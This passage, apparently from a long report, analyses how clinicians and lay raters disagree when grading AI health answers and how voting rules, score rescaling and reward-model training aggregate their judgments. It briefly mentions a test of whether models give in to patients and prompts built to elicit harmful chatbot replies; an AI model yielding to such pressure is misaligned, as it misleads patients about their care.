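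Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8% of the variation as pattern noise plus occasion noise. That figure is too high an estimate of noise, because their model has no term for the answer being rated. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, physicians who agree about both will still rate the two answers differently, and the model includes that difference in the 81.8%.

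The split rate allows a rough correction because, with two graders and yes/no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half the split rate, or about 0.11. Subtracting the physician variance leaves about 60% of the total variance as other disagreement. The remaining 22% reflects differences between answers that the graders agreed on. Even after this correction, individual strictness accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points.

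Physicians could still have firm personal views about particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for combinations of physician and criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance, about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. That is over three times the share for general strictness, but most of the disagreement is still tied to particular answers.

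Some of the remaining disagreement may be occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Nobody can measure it here because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were that inconsistent, many of the splits would come from occasion noise rather than differences of opinion between physicians.

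Other factors explained little of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians split. Physicians split more often on criteria with more value-laden wording, but wording and the lengths of the criterion and the answer together explained only about 1.2% of the variation. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model that used such surface features identified the split one only 58% of the time.

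### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Missing information was the clearest predictor of disagreement. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some conversations by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as uncertainty from an ambiguous question, or only uncertainty that medicine cannot yet resolve.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
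|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that clinicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when there was no uncertainty. For purely medical uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect is still possible.

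When nobody knows whether a treatment works, two physicians can easily agree that an answer should say so, but when a user leaves out their medical history, each physician has to imagine one. In the chest-tightness example, a physician who pictures a heavy smoker may want an ambulance, while one who pictures an anxious runner may think an appointment is enough.

But the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were judging. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate of any group (30%), so part of the effect may come from the criteria. Test designers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to each conversation, but real users often leave those facts out, so the test would become less realistic.

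### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

The results are much worse in Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists each rated all 360 answers that four models had written to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each answer, and used eight five-point scales on which 5 was always best.

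| Scale | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
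| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and every scale's ICC is below that. This may be partly because the answers were similar. If nearly all of them are fairly safe, there are few real differences to detect, and the ICC will be low even when the raters are only a point apart. The two harm scales had averages between 3.94 and 4.78, which suggests that this happened there.

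Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, but it was marginally higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The average distance of the three ratings from their mean was 0.602 points for those answers, 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), but it is about a seventh of a point.

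### Negative alpha and constant offsets

A negative alpha means raters differ more on the same answer than two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as one rater scoring high when the others score low, but it can also occur when some raters are consistently stricter than others.

Suppose one rater gives every answer a 2, another a 3, and a third a 4. Two ratings of the same answer always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set match one time in three. Alpha is then −0.5, even though no rater ranked any answer above another.

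The boundaries scale comes close to this. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. The paper also reports that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but this adds little because Rater C gave almost every answer a 2.

Shifting each rater's scores to a common average would remove such an offset. For boundaries, the variance between the three raters' averages is about 0.82, while the variance within each rater's scores is probably between 0.3 and 0.5 on average. The offset therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Removing it would raise the ICC from 0.09 to about 0.3 at most. That is still poor, because a rater who gives 92% of answers the same score provides very little information about which ones are better. On active listening, the three averages are within 0.4 points of each other, so the shift would probably change little.

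Whether to remove the offset depends on the purpose. A developer can reasonably subtract each rater's strictness when ranking four models, but not when deciding whether one answer is good enough to release. In that decision, a 2 from Rater C and a 4 from Rater A are close to opposite verdicts, and subtracting the difference would hide the disagreement.

### Different clinical philosophies, or three individuals

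Jafari and colleagues then asked the psychiatrists why they had rated the answers as they did. Rater A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B looked at whether the user would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Rater C emphasised cultural context. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A thought it was enough for the answer to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help.

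Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent, defensible clinical philosophies, and that averaging them gives a score that represents nobody's judgment. Rater B said that "there's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because it might only teach the raters to conform.

The study had only three raters, one per philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of a philosophy from that of a personal habit, such as avoiding the top of the scale. The interviews came after the ratings, so the raters may have come up with reasons for scores they had already given. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the study doesn't show how stable the ratings were.

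The paper also misinterprets Rater C's harm scores. It takes high scores to mean more harm, and concludes that Rater C found the answers more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other raters did. But the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's scores indicate less harm than those of the other two raters. Perhaps Rater C considered the answers harmless but inadequate, which would be just as coherent. But if a coherent philosophy can be found to fit either result, coherence is weak evidence that the philosophy produced the ratings.

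The case for a real disagreement over standards is strongest on boundaries, where Rater C's stated rule matches the scores, but the rubric made the disagreement worse. A 4 means "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", while a 2 means no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends professional care without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Rater A apparently gave more weight to the referral, and Rater C to the missing disclaimer.

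### Why individual raters matter more in one study

Which physician does the rating accounts for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, while constant differences between raters account for about two-thirds of the variance on Jafari's boundaries scale. The rating format explains much of this gap. A physician checking whether an answer meets a specific criterion decides yes or no, and general strictness matters only in borderline cases. On a broad five-point scale, each rater has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and that decision affects every score. HealthBench's physicians also used criteria that several colleagues had already validated.

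The number of raters also matters, because one unusually strict rater has more influence on a small panel. That person is one of three raters on Jafari's panel but would be one of 186 in HealthBench. Even on Jafari's panel, the strict rater's scores differed greatly from the others' on only some scales.

The two findings are also more compatible than they look. A physician who insists on disclaimers but is otherwise lenient would say "not met" more often than other physicians on HealthBench criteria about disclaimers and "met" more often elsewhere, and could end up with an average rate of "met" overall. Such differences in philosophy would appear mostly as pattern noise, which the 2.4% doesn't include. The 8% for combinations of physician and criterion is closer to what Jafari and colleagues describe.

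Yes/no criteria don't guarantee agreement, however, as HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 shows. Agreement is much better when raters can point to something in the text. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test set of simulated emergency care, two physicians judged 95 conversations for whether the model had given in to the patient, and reached a kappa of 0.936.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison, because the same ten physicians did two tasks on the same 200 questions without calibration. When they used a reference answer to mark answers as correct or incorrect, pairs of physicians reached an average kappa of 0.612. When they rated how difficult the questions were, alpha was only 0.208. The option to abstain, which the physicians used more often on harder questions, raised the kappa.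 Similarly, Chi and colleagues' two annotators agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user but much less on whether it endorsed the user's account.

Clinicians can also agree fairly well about suicide risk. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians per conversation. They filled in a form of 30 specific items that determined each rating, rather than rating by overall impression, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.77. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and got feedback on their agreement along the way, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. They still disagreed on about 25% of the ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the most extreme, with one rating "Best Practice"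 and the other "High Potential for Harm".

| Study | Raters | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | 2 physicians | Did the model give in to the patient? | Kappa 0.94 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | Five aspects of safety, from a 30-item form | Alpha 0.77 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | Is the answer correct, given a reference? | Kappa 0.61 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Does the answer meet a consensus criterion? | Kappa about 0.36, from the split rate |
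| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | How difficult is the question? | Alpha 0.21 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The order of the rows is more informative than the distances between them. Pairs of Bentley's clinicians agreed on 83% of ratings, and pairs of HealthBench's physicians agreed on about 78%. This small difference looks much larger in alpha and kappa, which correct for chance agreement. Chance agreement is about 65% in HealthBench but about 28% in Bentley, because Bentley's clinicians spread their ratings over four categories.

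### What better rubrics can fix

Clearer wording can greatly reduce disagreement about whether an answer meets a criterion. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...* (2026), Reese, Haimes and colleagues worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven yes/no criteria for replies to people with psychosis. They tried the criteria on three spare examples and refined the definitions that produced poor agreement. Two raters then applied them to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80.

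Neither rater had clinical training, so their agreement shows that two people can apply a well-written rule in the same way, not that clinicians agree about psychosis. Clinicians may still dispute the rule. One of the seven criteria treats challenging or questioning a delusion as a fault, yet the paper also cites clinical guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A psychiatrist could apply that criterion the same way as everyone else and still think it penalises good practice.

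Rubrics can also specify what counts when an answer only implies something. For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions, each either "met" or "not met". They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on each label. The groups averaged 0.772, while random guessing would score about 0.5.

The group of mostly residents and the group of mostly more senior physicians marked similar shares of criteria as met (51% and 54%). Agreement varied more with which model wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. The cases with the lowest agreement often involved plausible answers that only implied emergency thresholds, medication limits or follow-up plans. Stating in the rubric whether an implied instruction counts would probably resolve many of these disagreements.

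In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated individual sentences, but more about relevance when they rated whole answers. Neither method produced good agreement about whether an answer communicated risks. Kappa was 0.24 for whole answers and between 0.27 and 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, so raters have to decide for themselves what the answer should have said. Bologna and colleagues suggest testing a checklist of the relevant risks for each question, which would settle that in advance.

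Sentence-level rating can also keep other qualities from influencing judgments of correctness. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. These were the shortest answers in the study, and raters may have marked them down for saying too little. Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for the whole answer. Rating three sentences gave nearly the same results as rating six and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

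None of these changes resolves a disagreement about standards. Jafari's boundaries scale could be split into two yes/no criteria, whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care. Raters A and C would probably agree on whether an answer met each one, but would still disagree about how many points the first should carry. Bentley and colleagues' rubric sets this in advance by classifying a failure to disclose AI status as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Clinicians who follow it will give the same rating whatever they think of disclosure, so their agreement is not evidence that the classification is right. The rubric's developers invited comments from clinicians, AI companies and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, but made the final choice themselves.

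## Counting votes and averaging scores

The simplest aggregation rules use only the ratings and the raters' groups. Thirteen of the 20 raters accepted the chest-tightness answer, so it passes a pooled vote, in which every rater has one vote, with 65%. Equal group weight gives each group the same total weight whatever its size, which amounts to averaging the three acceptance rates:

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.833 + 0.70}{3} = 0.594$$

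Each clinician now holds a twelfth of the total weight and each community rater a thirtieth. The answer still passes because the two groups that accept it outweigh the one that rejects it.

To reject the answer, an evaluator has to favour the clinicians further. If the clinicians as a group count $w$ times as much as each of the other groups, the acceptance rate is

$$\frac{0.25w + 0.833 + 0.70}{w + 2}$$

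This falls to 50% when $w$ is about 2.13, at which point the clinicians hold 52% of the weight.

That threshold depends heavily on each clinician's vote. If the one who accepted the answer had rejected it too, a weight of 1.07 would have been enough. If one of the three who rejected it had accepted it, the clinicians would be evenly split, and no weight could bring acceptance below half. With a panel this small, recruiting more clinicians matters more than deciding whether their votes should count double or triple.

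### How recruitment changes the result

A pooled vote changes with the number of people recruited from each group, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose more clinicians join and split the way the first four did. With 16 clinicians in total, the vote is tied at 16 to 16, and with 20 the answer fails with 17 of 36 votes. If the organisers instead add 90 community raters, who accept at the same 70% rate, the answer gets 76 of 110 votes. It would still get 75 if all four clinicians rejected it. Members of the public are usually the easiest raters to recruit, so pooled votes will tend to move towards their view.

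Equal group weight removes this problem but makes the result depend on how the evaluator defines the groups, and the two definitions here are both defensible. If patients and community raters form a single lay group, 12 of its 16 members accept the answer, and averaging that 75% with the experts' 25% gives 50%, a tie. If the evaluator instead keeps patients separate and splits the community raters into two age groups that each accept at 70%, the average rises to 62%.

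*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) supports majority voting on yes/no questions with a good argument, a proof that a majority vote in a large enough random sample comes close to maximising the share of the population that agrees with the outcome. But the 20 raters are not a random sample of any population, since a fifth of them are clinicians and no population has that large a share. Even if the clinicians and lay raters were each randomly sampled from their own groups, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points under both rules, so neither 65% nor 59.4% is clearly above half. Agreement is also the right target only when raters disagree about standards, not when they disagree about facts, as with the antacid claim.

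### Mean, median and majority

With yes/no votes, the acceptance rate is the mean of the votes and the majority verdict is their median. On a five-point scale, the rules can differ more. The table shows invented ratings from five people, with a 4 or 5 counted as acceptance.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 60% |
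| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 40% |

The mean is the same for an answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that divides the raters. The median separates those two cases, but it does not reflect the two ratings of 1 that the second answer received. It is also unstable when raters are polarised. Between the second and third rows, one rater changes from 5 to 1, which moves the median by four points and the mean by less than one. Any single number is a poor summary of ratings this divided.

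A habitually strict rater lowers the mean score of every answer they rate, which matters most when answers have to pass a fixed cut-off. Using the median partly protects against this. In Jafari and colleagues' study, Rater C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries. When the other two psychiatrists both gave ratings above 2, the median was the lower of their ratings, so Rater C still pulled the result down, but by less than in an average.

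Majority voting does not correct for strictness, because a strict rater's 3 counts as a rejection even if it means the same as a colleague's 4. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), mixing strict and lenient raters increased the error of majority voting and made its rankings less stable. Methods that estimate how individual raters behave were less affected.

Raters can also exaggerate on purpose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters whose honest scores out of 10 are 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5. If the first rater reports 0, the mean falls to 4, closer to the 3 that this rater thinks is right, but the median stays at 6. A rater who only wants the median to be near their own honest score can never gain by misreporting it. This matters most when raters know what is at stake,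 for example when clinicians expect lay raters to approve an answer that the clinicians consider dangerous.

### Rescaling each rater's scores

Evaluators often try to remove strictness by rescaling. The usual method converts each rating into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's own average:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

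After rescaling, a rater who gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 has the same scores as one who gives them 3, 4 and 5. But a rater who gives 1, 1 and 2 because all three answers seem unsafe also has the same scores as one who gives 4, 4 and 5. Rescaling discards the raters' judgment of how good the answers are overall. If an evaluator rescales the clinicians' and the patients' ratings, each group averages zero, and the evaluator can no longer see whether the clinicians rated the whole set lower.

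Z-scoring also assumes that raters saw comparable answers. A clinician who received all the suicide conversations may have a low average because those answers were worse. Z-scoring also amplifies unusual ratings from people who seldom vary their scores. A 4 for boundaries from Rater C would become a z-score of roughly 3 to 4, while a 4 from Rater A, whose average was 3.82, would be only slightly above zero.

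The evidence for rescaling is mixed. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from professional translators, some of whom were much harsher than others, and used the ratings to simulate repeated studies. They recommend rescaling to z-scores only weakly, because it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. They strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, so that a rater's strictness affects all systems alike.

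In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and rescaled scores ranked the systems differently. A human translation that should ideally have come first came last even after rescaling. Rescaling can't help when raters misjudge quality. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) argues that people's scales differ in more complicated ways than one person scoring consistently higher or using a wider range. It quotes a chair of a large machine learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

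Keeping only each rater's ranking discards even more information. Wang and Shah consider two reviewers with unknown scales, each of whom scores one of two papers, assigned at random. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so there are no rankings to use. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The better paper then scores 0.8 higher than the other if the lenient reviewer gets it, but 0.4 lower if the strict reviewer does. A bigger gap is therefore better evidence for the higher-scored paper, and picking that paper with a probability that grows with the gap beats a coin toss whatever the two scales are.

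Some alternatives preserve the level. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement, a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of what they rate and puts both on a common scale. The evaluator can then decide whether to correct for severity, which is harder to do sensibly when clinicians may be severe because of something they know.

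### Ranking several responses

Developers often need to pick the best of several responses, which raises a problem that a single yes/no verdict doesn't. Suppose the 20 raters compare three new replies to the chest-tightness message. "Ambulance" tells the user in two blunt sentences to call an ambulance. "Questions" asks about other symptoms before giving advice. "Explanation" explains the possible causes and recommends seeing a doctor in the morning.

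| Raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clinicians | Ambulance | Questions | Explanation |
| 6 patients | Questions | Explanation | Ambulance |
| 9 community raters | Explanation | Ambulance | Questions |
| 1 community rater | Questions | Explanation | Ambulance |

The clinicians rank the replies by how soon the user gets care, the patients mainly by how much attention the reply pays to the person, and most community raters by how complete an answer it gives. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Majorities prefer Ambulance to Questions (13 to 7), Questions to Explanation (11 to 9), and Explanation to Ambulance (16 to 4). Giving each group equal weight produces the same cycle, because two of the three groups support each preference.

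Whoever sets the order of comparisons can now choose the winner. If Ambulance and Questions are compared first, Ambulance advances and then loses to Explanation. If Questions and Explanation are compared first, Questions advances and then loses to Ambulance. If Explanation and Ambulance are compared first, Explanation advances and then loses to Questions.

Other voting rules handle the cycle differently. The Borda count gives a response 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and Explanation wins with 25 points to 18 for Questions and 17 for Ambulance. Instant runoff eliminates Ambulance, which has the fewest first places. Its four supporters' votes then go to Questions, which beats Explanation 11 to 9. The Copeland rule counts how many majority contests each response wins, and all three tie with one each.

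A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no competing choice can beat the lottery on average. Here it gives Questions 60%, Explanation 30% and Ambulance 10%. This is even-handed, but a health service would struggle to explain why two people with the same symptom got different advice.

Disagreement doesn't always produce a cycle. If an odd number of raters judge responses only by how urgent the advice is, and each likes a response less the further its urgency is from the level they prefer, majority voting always produces a ranking without cycles. The 20 raters' votes form a cycle because the groups care about different things, and the studies of how caregivers, patients and clinicians judge answers suggest that such differences are realistic.

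### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever choice of voting rule removes the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, a finite number of people each rank some alternatives, with ties allowed, and a rule turns their rankings into a collective preference. Arrow asked for five things:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
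- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the result ranks $x$ strictly above $y$.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective preference, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$.

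With more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting violates social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count violates independence, because a rater can change the order of two responses by moving a third. If an evaluator treats the three groups as three voters, a rule that meets the other four conditions must make one group the dictator, as "let the clinicians decide" does. The theorem doesn't apply to accepting or rejecting a single answer, which involves only two alternatives. Qiu shows that similar impossibility results hold for sampled raters when there are three or more alternatives.

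Scores can avoid Arrow's theorem if they mean the same thing for different people. Under Arrow's independence condition, the collective order of two responses can depend only on which one each person prefers, not on how strongly. Comparable scores relax this condition by allowing the order to depend on everyone's scores for those two responses. Averaging then satisfies the relaxed condition and the other four. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising escape from the theorem. Median grades also work if the number of raters is odd and they share an understanding of the grades.

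Averaging assumes that different people's scores are comparable, which is a demanding assumption. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences had no meaning. The economist Amartya Sen showed that using numerical scores doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility result if each person's scores are on a private scale. Even after training together, the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the same answers scores of both 2 and 4. Scores from clinicians and patients are probably even less comparable.

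Rescaling doesn't restore comparability, and it brings back the dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose one rater gives responses A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 1, and another gives them 3, 4 and 1. If we convert each rater's scores to z-scores, A beats B. But if the second rater raises only C's score, from 1 to 3, that rater's scores become less spread out, so the one-point preference for B over A counts for more, and B beats A.

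### Reward models and the Borda count

Many developers combine preferences without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in scores into a probability.

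*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when raters disagree, this training ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores, provided that the developer knows the true share of raters who prefer each response in every pair and the model can give each response any reward. A response's Borda score here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random candidate response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had already brought this result, which has much older roots, to language model training.

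The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any response's reward can't improve the predictions, so the slope of the training loss with respect to each reward is zero. This gives, for every response $y$,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

The left side is how often raters prefer $y$ to a random candidate $z$, and the right side is how often the model predicts they will. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, because $z$ is always drawn from the same candidates. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

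The winning reply can differ from the one most raters rank first. Suppose one reply advises the user to go to an emergency department tonight, another to see a doctor tomorrow, and a third to see one within the week. Of 20 raters, 11 rank the replies Tonight, Tomorrow, Week, from best to worst. The other 9 rank them Tomorrow, Week, Tonight.

| Response | Preferred to Tonight | Preferred to Tomorrow | Preferred to Week | Average | Fitted reward |
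|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.00 |
| Tomorrow | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Week | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Tonight beats each of the others by 11 to 9, so a majority vote would choose it. Tomorrow gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to Week. The fitted model predicts that 63% of raters prefer Tomorrow to Tonight, but only 45% do.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace the split in votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. This changes the winner, because training then follows the Copeland rule, under which Tonight wins. The step therefore determines which advice the model learns to give, even though an engineer may see it as cleaning up noise.

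Real reward models don't follow the theorem exactly. They are trained on few comparisons per response, and the same parameters determine all the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models of this kind can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better.

### Mixing expert and lay comparisons

When a dataset contains comparisons from clinicians and lay raters without recording who made each one, training treats all the raters as one population, and each group's weight is its share of the comparisons. If four clinicians label 100 pairs each and 16 lay raters label 500 each, the clinicians supply under 5% of the data.

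Broadly acceptable answers tend to beat divisive ones in such a dataset, as Tomorrow beats Tonight. That can be a fair compromise if the raters agree on the risk and differ only over how much inconvenience it justifies. It is bad if the raters who want the user to go tonight know that the symptom is dangerous and the others don't. Halpern and colleagues mention the older criticism that the Borda count favours bland options, and in health it seems likely to favour vague advice to "speak to a professional".

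Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. If mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. They prove that no method can always rank responses by average satisfaction from comparisons alone. Similarly, a clinician who thinks the antacid sentence could kill someone contributes one comparison, and so does a patient who slightly prefers the tone.

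The same paper includes an experiment on a public dataset whose raters had followed different instructions. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
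|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the safety. A developer who merges clinicians' judgments of safety with patients' judgments of helpfulness would create the same kind of mixture, although the raters here weren't divided into experts and lay people. A variant that estimated a range of rewards for each response and used the low end reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

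The Borda count also rewards misreporting. Raters who favour Tonight consider it the safest advice and Week the most dangerous. If eight of these eleven raters nevertheless chose Week over Tomorrow whenever they saw that pair, Tonight would win by 22 Borda points to 21.

Near-duplicate replies can change the result even when everyone reports their preferences truthfully. Suppose the third reply is not Week but a reworded copy of Tomorrow that everyone finds slightly worse. The rankings are the same as before, so Tomorrow gets the highest reward, although Tonight would win 11 to 9 without the copy. How often each kind of reply appears also matters, because a response's Borda score depends on the candidates it is compared with. Given the percentages in the table on the three replies, Tomorrow outranks Tonight only if the third reply makes up more than a tenth of the candidates. Language models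 produce many variants of the same answer, so this share may depend more on how the developer sampled the replies than on anyone's preferences.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward training is vulnerable to near-duplicate responses. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance got the highest rewards at first, but after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, descriptions of art did. They chose this example to illustrate the problem and don't claim to know how common it is in practice. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, which kept the rewards roughly stable. It requires a measure of similarity, and a poor one could treat "call an ambulance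 if it spreads" and "call an ambulance now" as copies.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose an aggregation rule deliberately, because training otherwise applies one that nobody has discussed. They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each pick a different winner. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and an explicitly chosen rule combines the rankings before reward training begins. They expect this to be fairer, to produce more accurate feedback on factual questions because diverse raters miss less, and to win broader acceptance. They leave open whether experienced raters' judgments should count for more, which standard democratic voting rules forbid.

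These benefits are mostly predictions, and Arrow's theorem means that even an openly chosen rule can't meet every reasonable condition. But openness lets people challenge an imperfect rule. For example, clinicians who know that a reward model follows the Borda count can object that it favours compromise on questions of fact.

Other papers defend the simple rules. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) describes majority voting as simple, transparent and easy to reproduce, and notes that split votes show which items need an expert's review. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) notes that majority voting needs no training data, and cites earlier studies in which it beat more complex statistical models when there were 10 to 20 fairly good raters. Complex models can fit noise when there are few ratings,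 as there usually are in health.

Both works are about combining labels from language models, and the conditions they set are hard to meet when experts and lay people disagree. Majority voting works well if raters are about equally competent and make independent mistakes. But clinicians and lay raters aren't equally competent on medical facts, and people who share a false belief make the same mistake.

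The transparency argument is strongest for verdicts on single answers. A reader who has the three groups' acceptance rates can recompute the chest-tightness verdict under any weights in a minute. Changing the group weights in a trained reward model requires the developer to retrain it, which is possible only if the dataset records which group made each comparison.

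## Weighting raters by their accuracy

When raters disagree about a fact, an evaluator can give more weight to those who are more often right. A formula can set the weights, but it requires knowing how accurate each rater is and whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes. Evaluators seldom know these things, which can affect the verdict.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for counting votes on factual questions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem as applying to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all raters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that raters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's accuracy then increases with the (odd) number of raters and approaches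 100%.

A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

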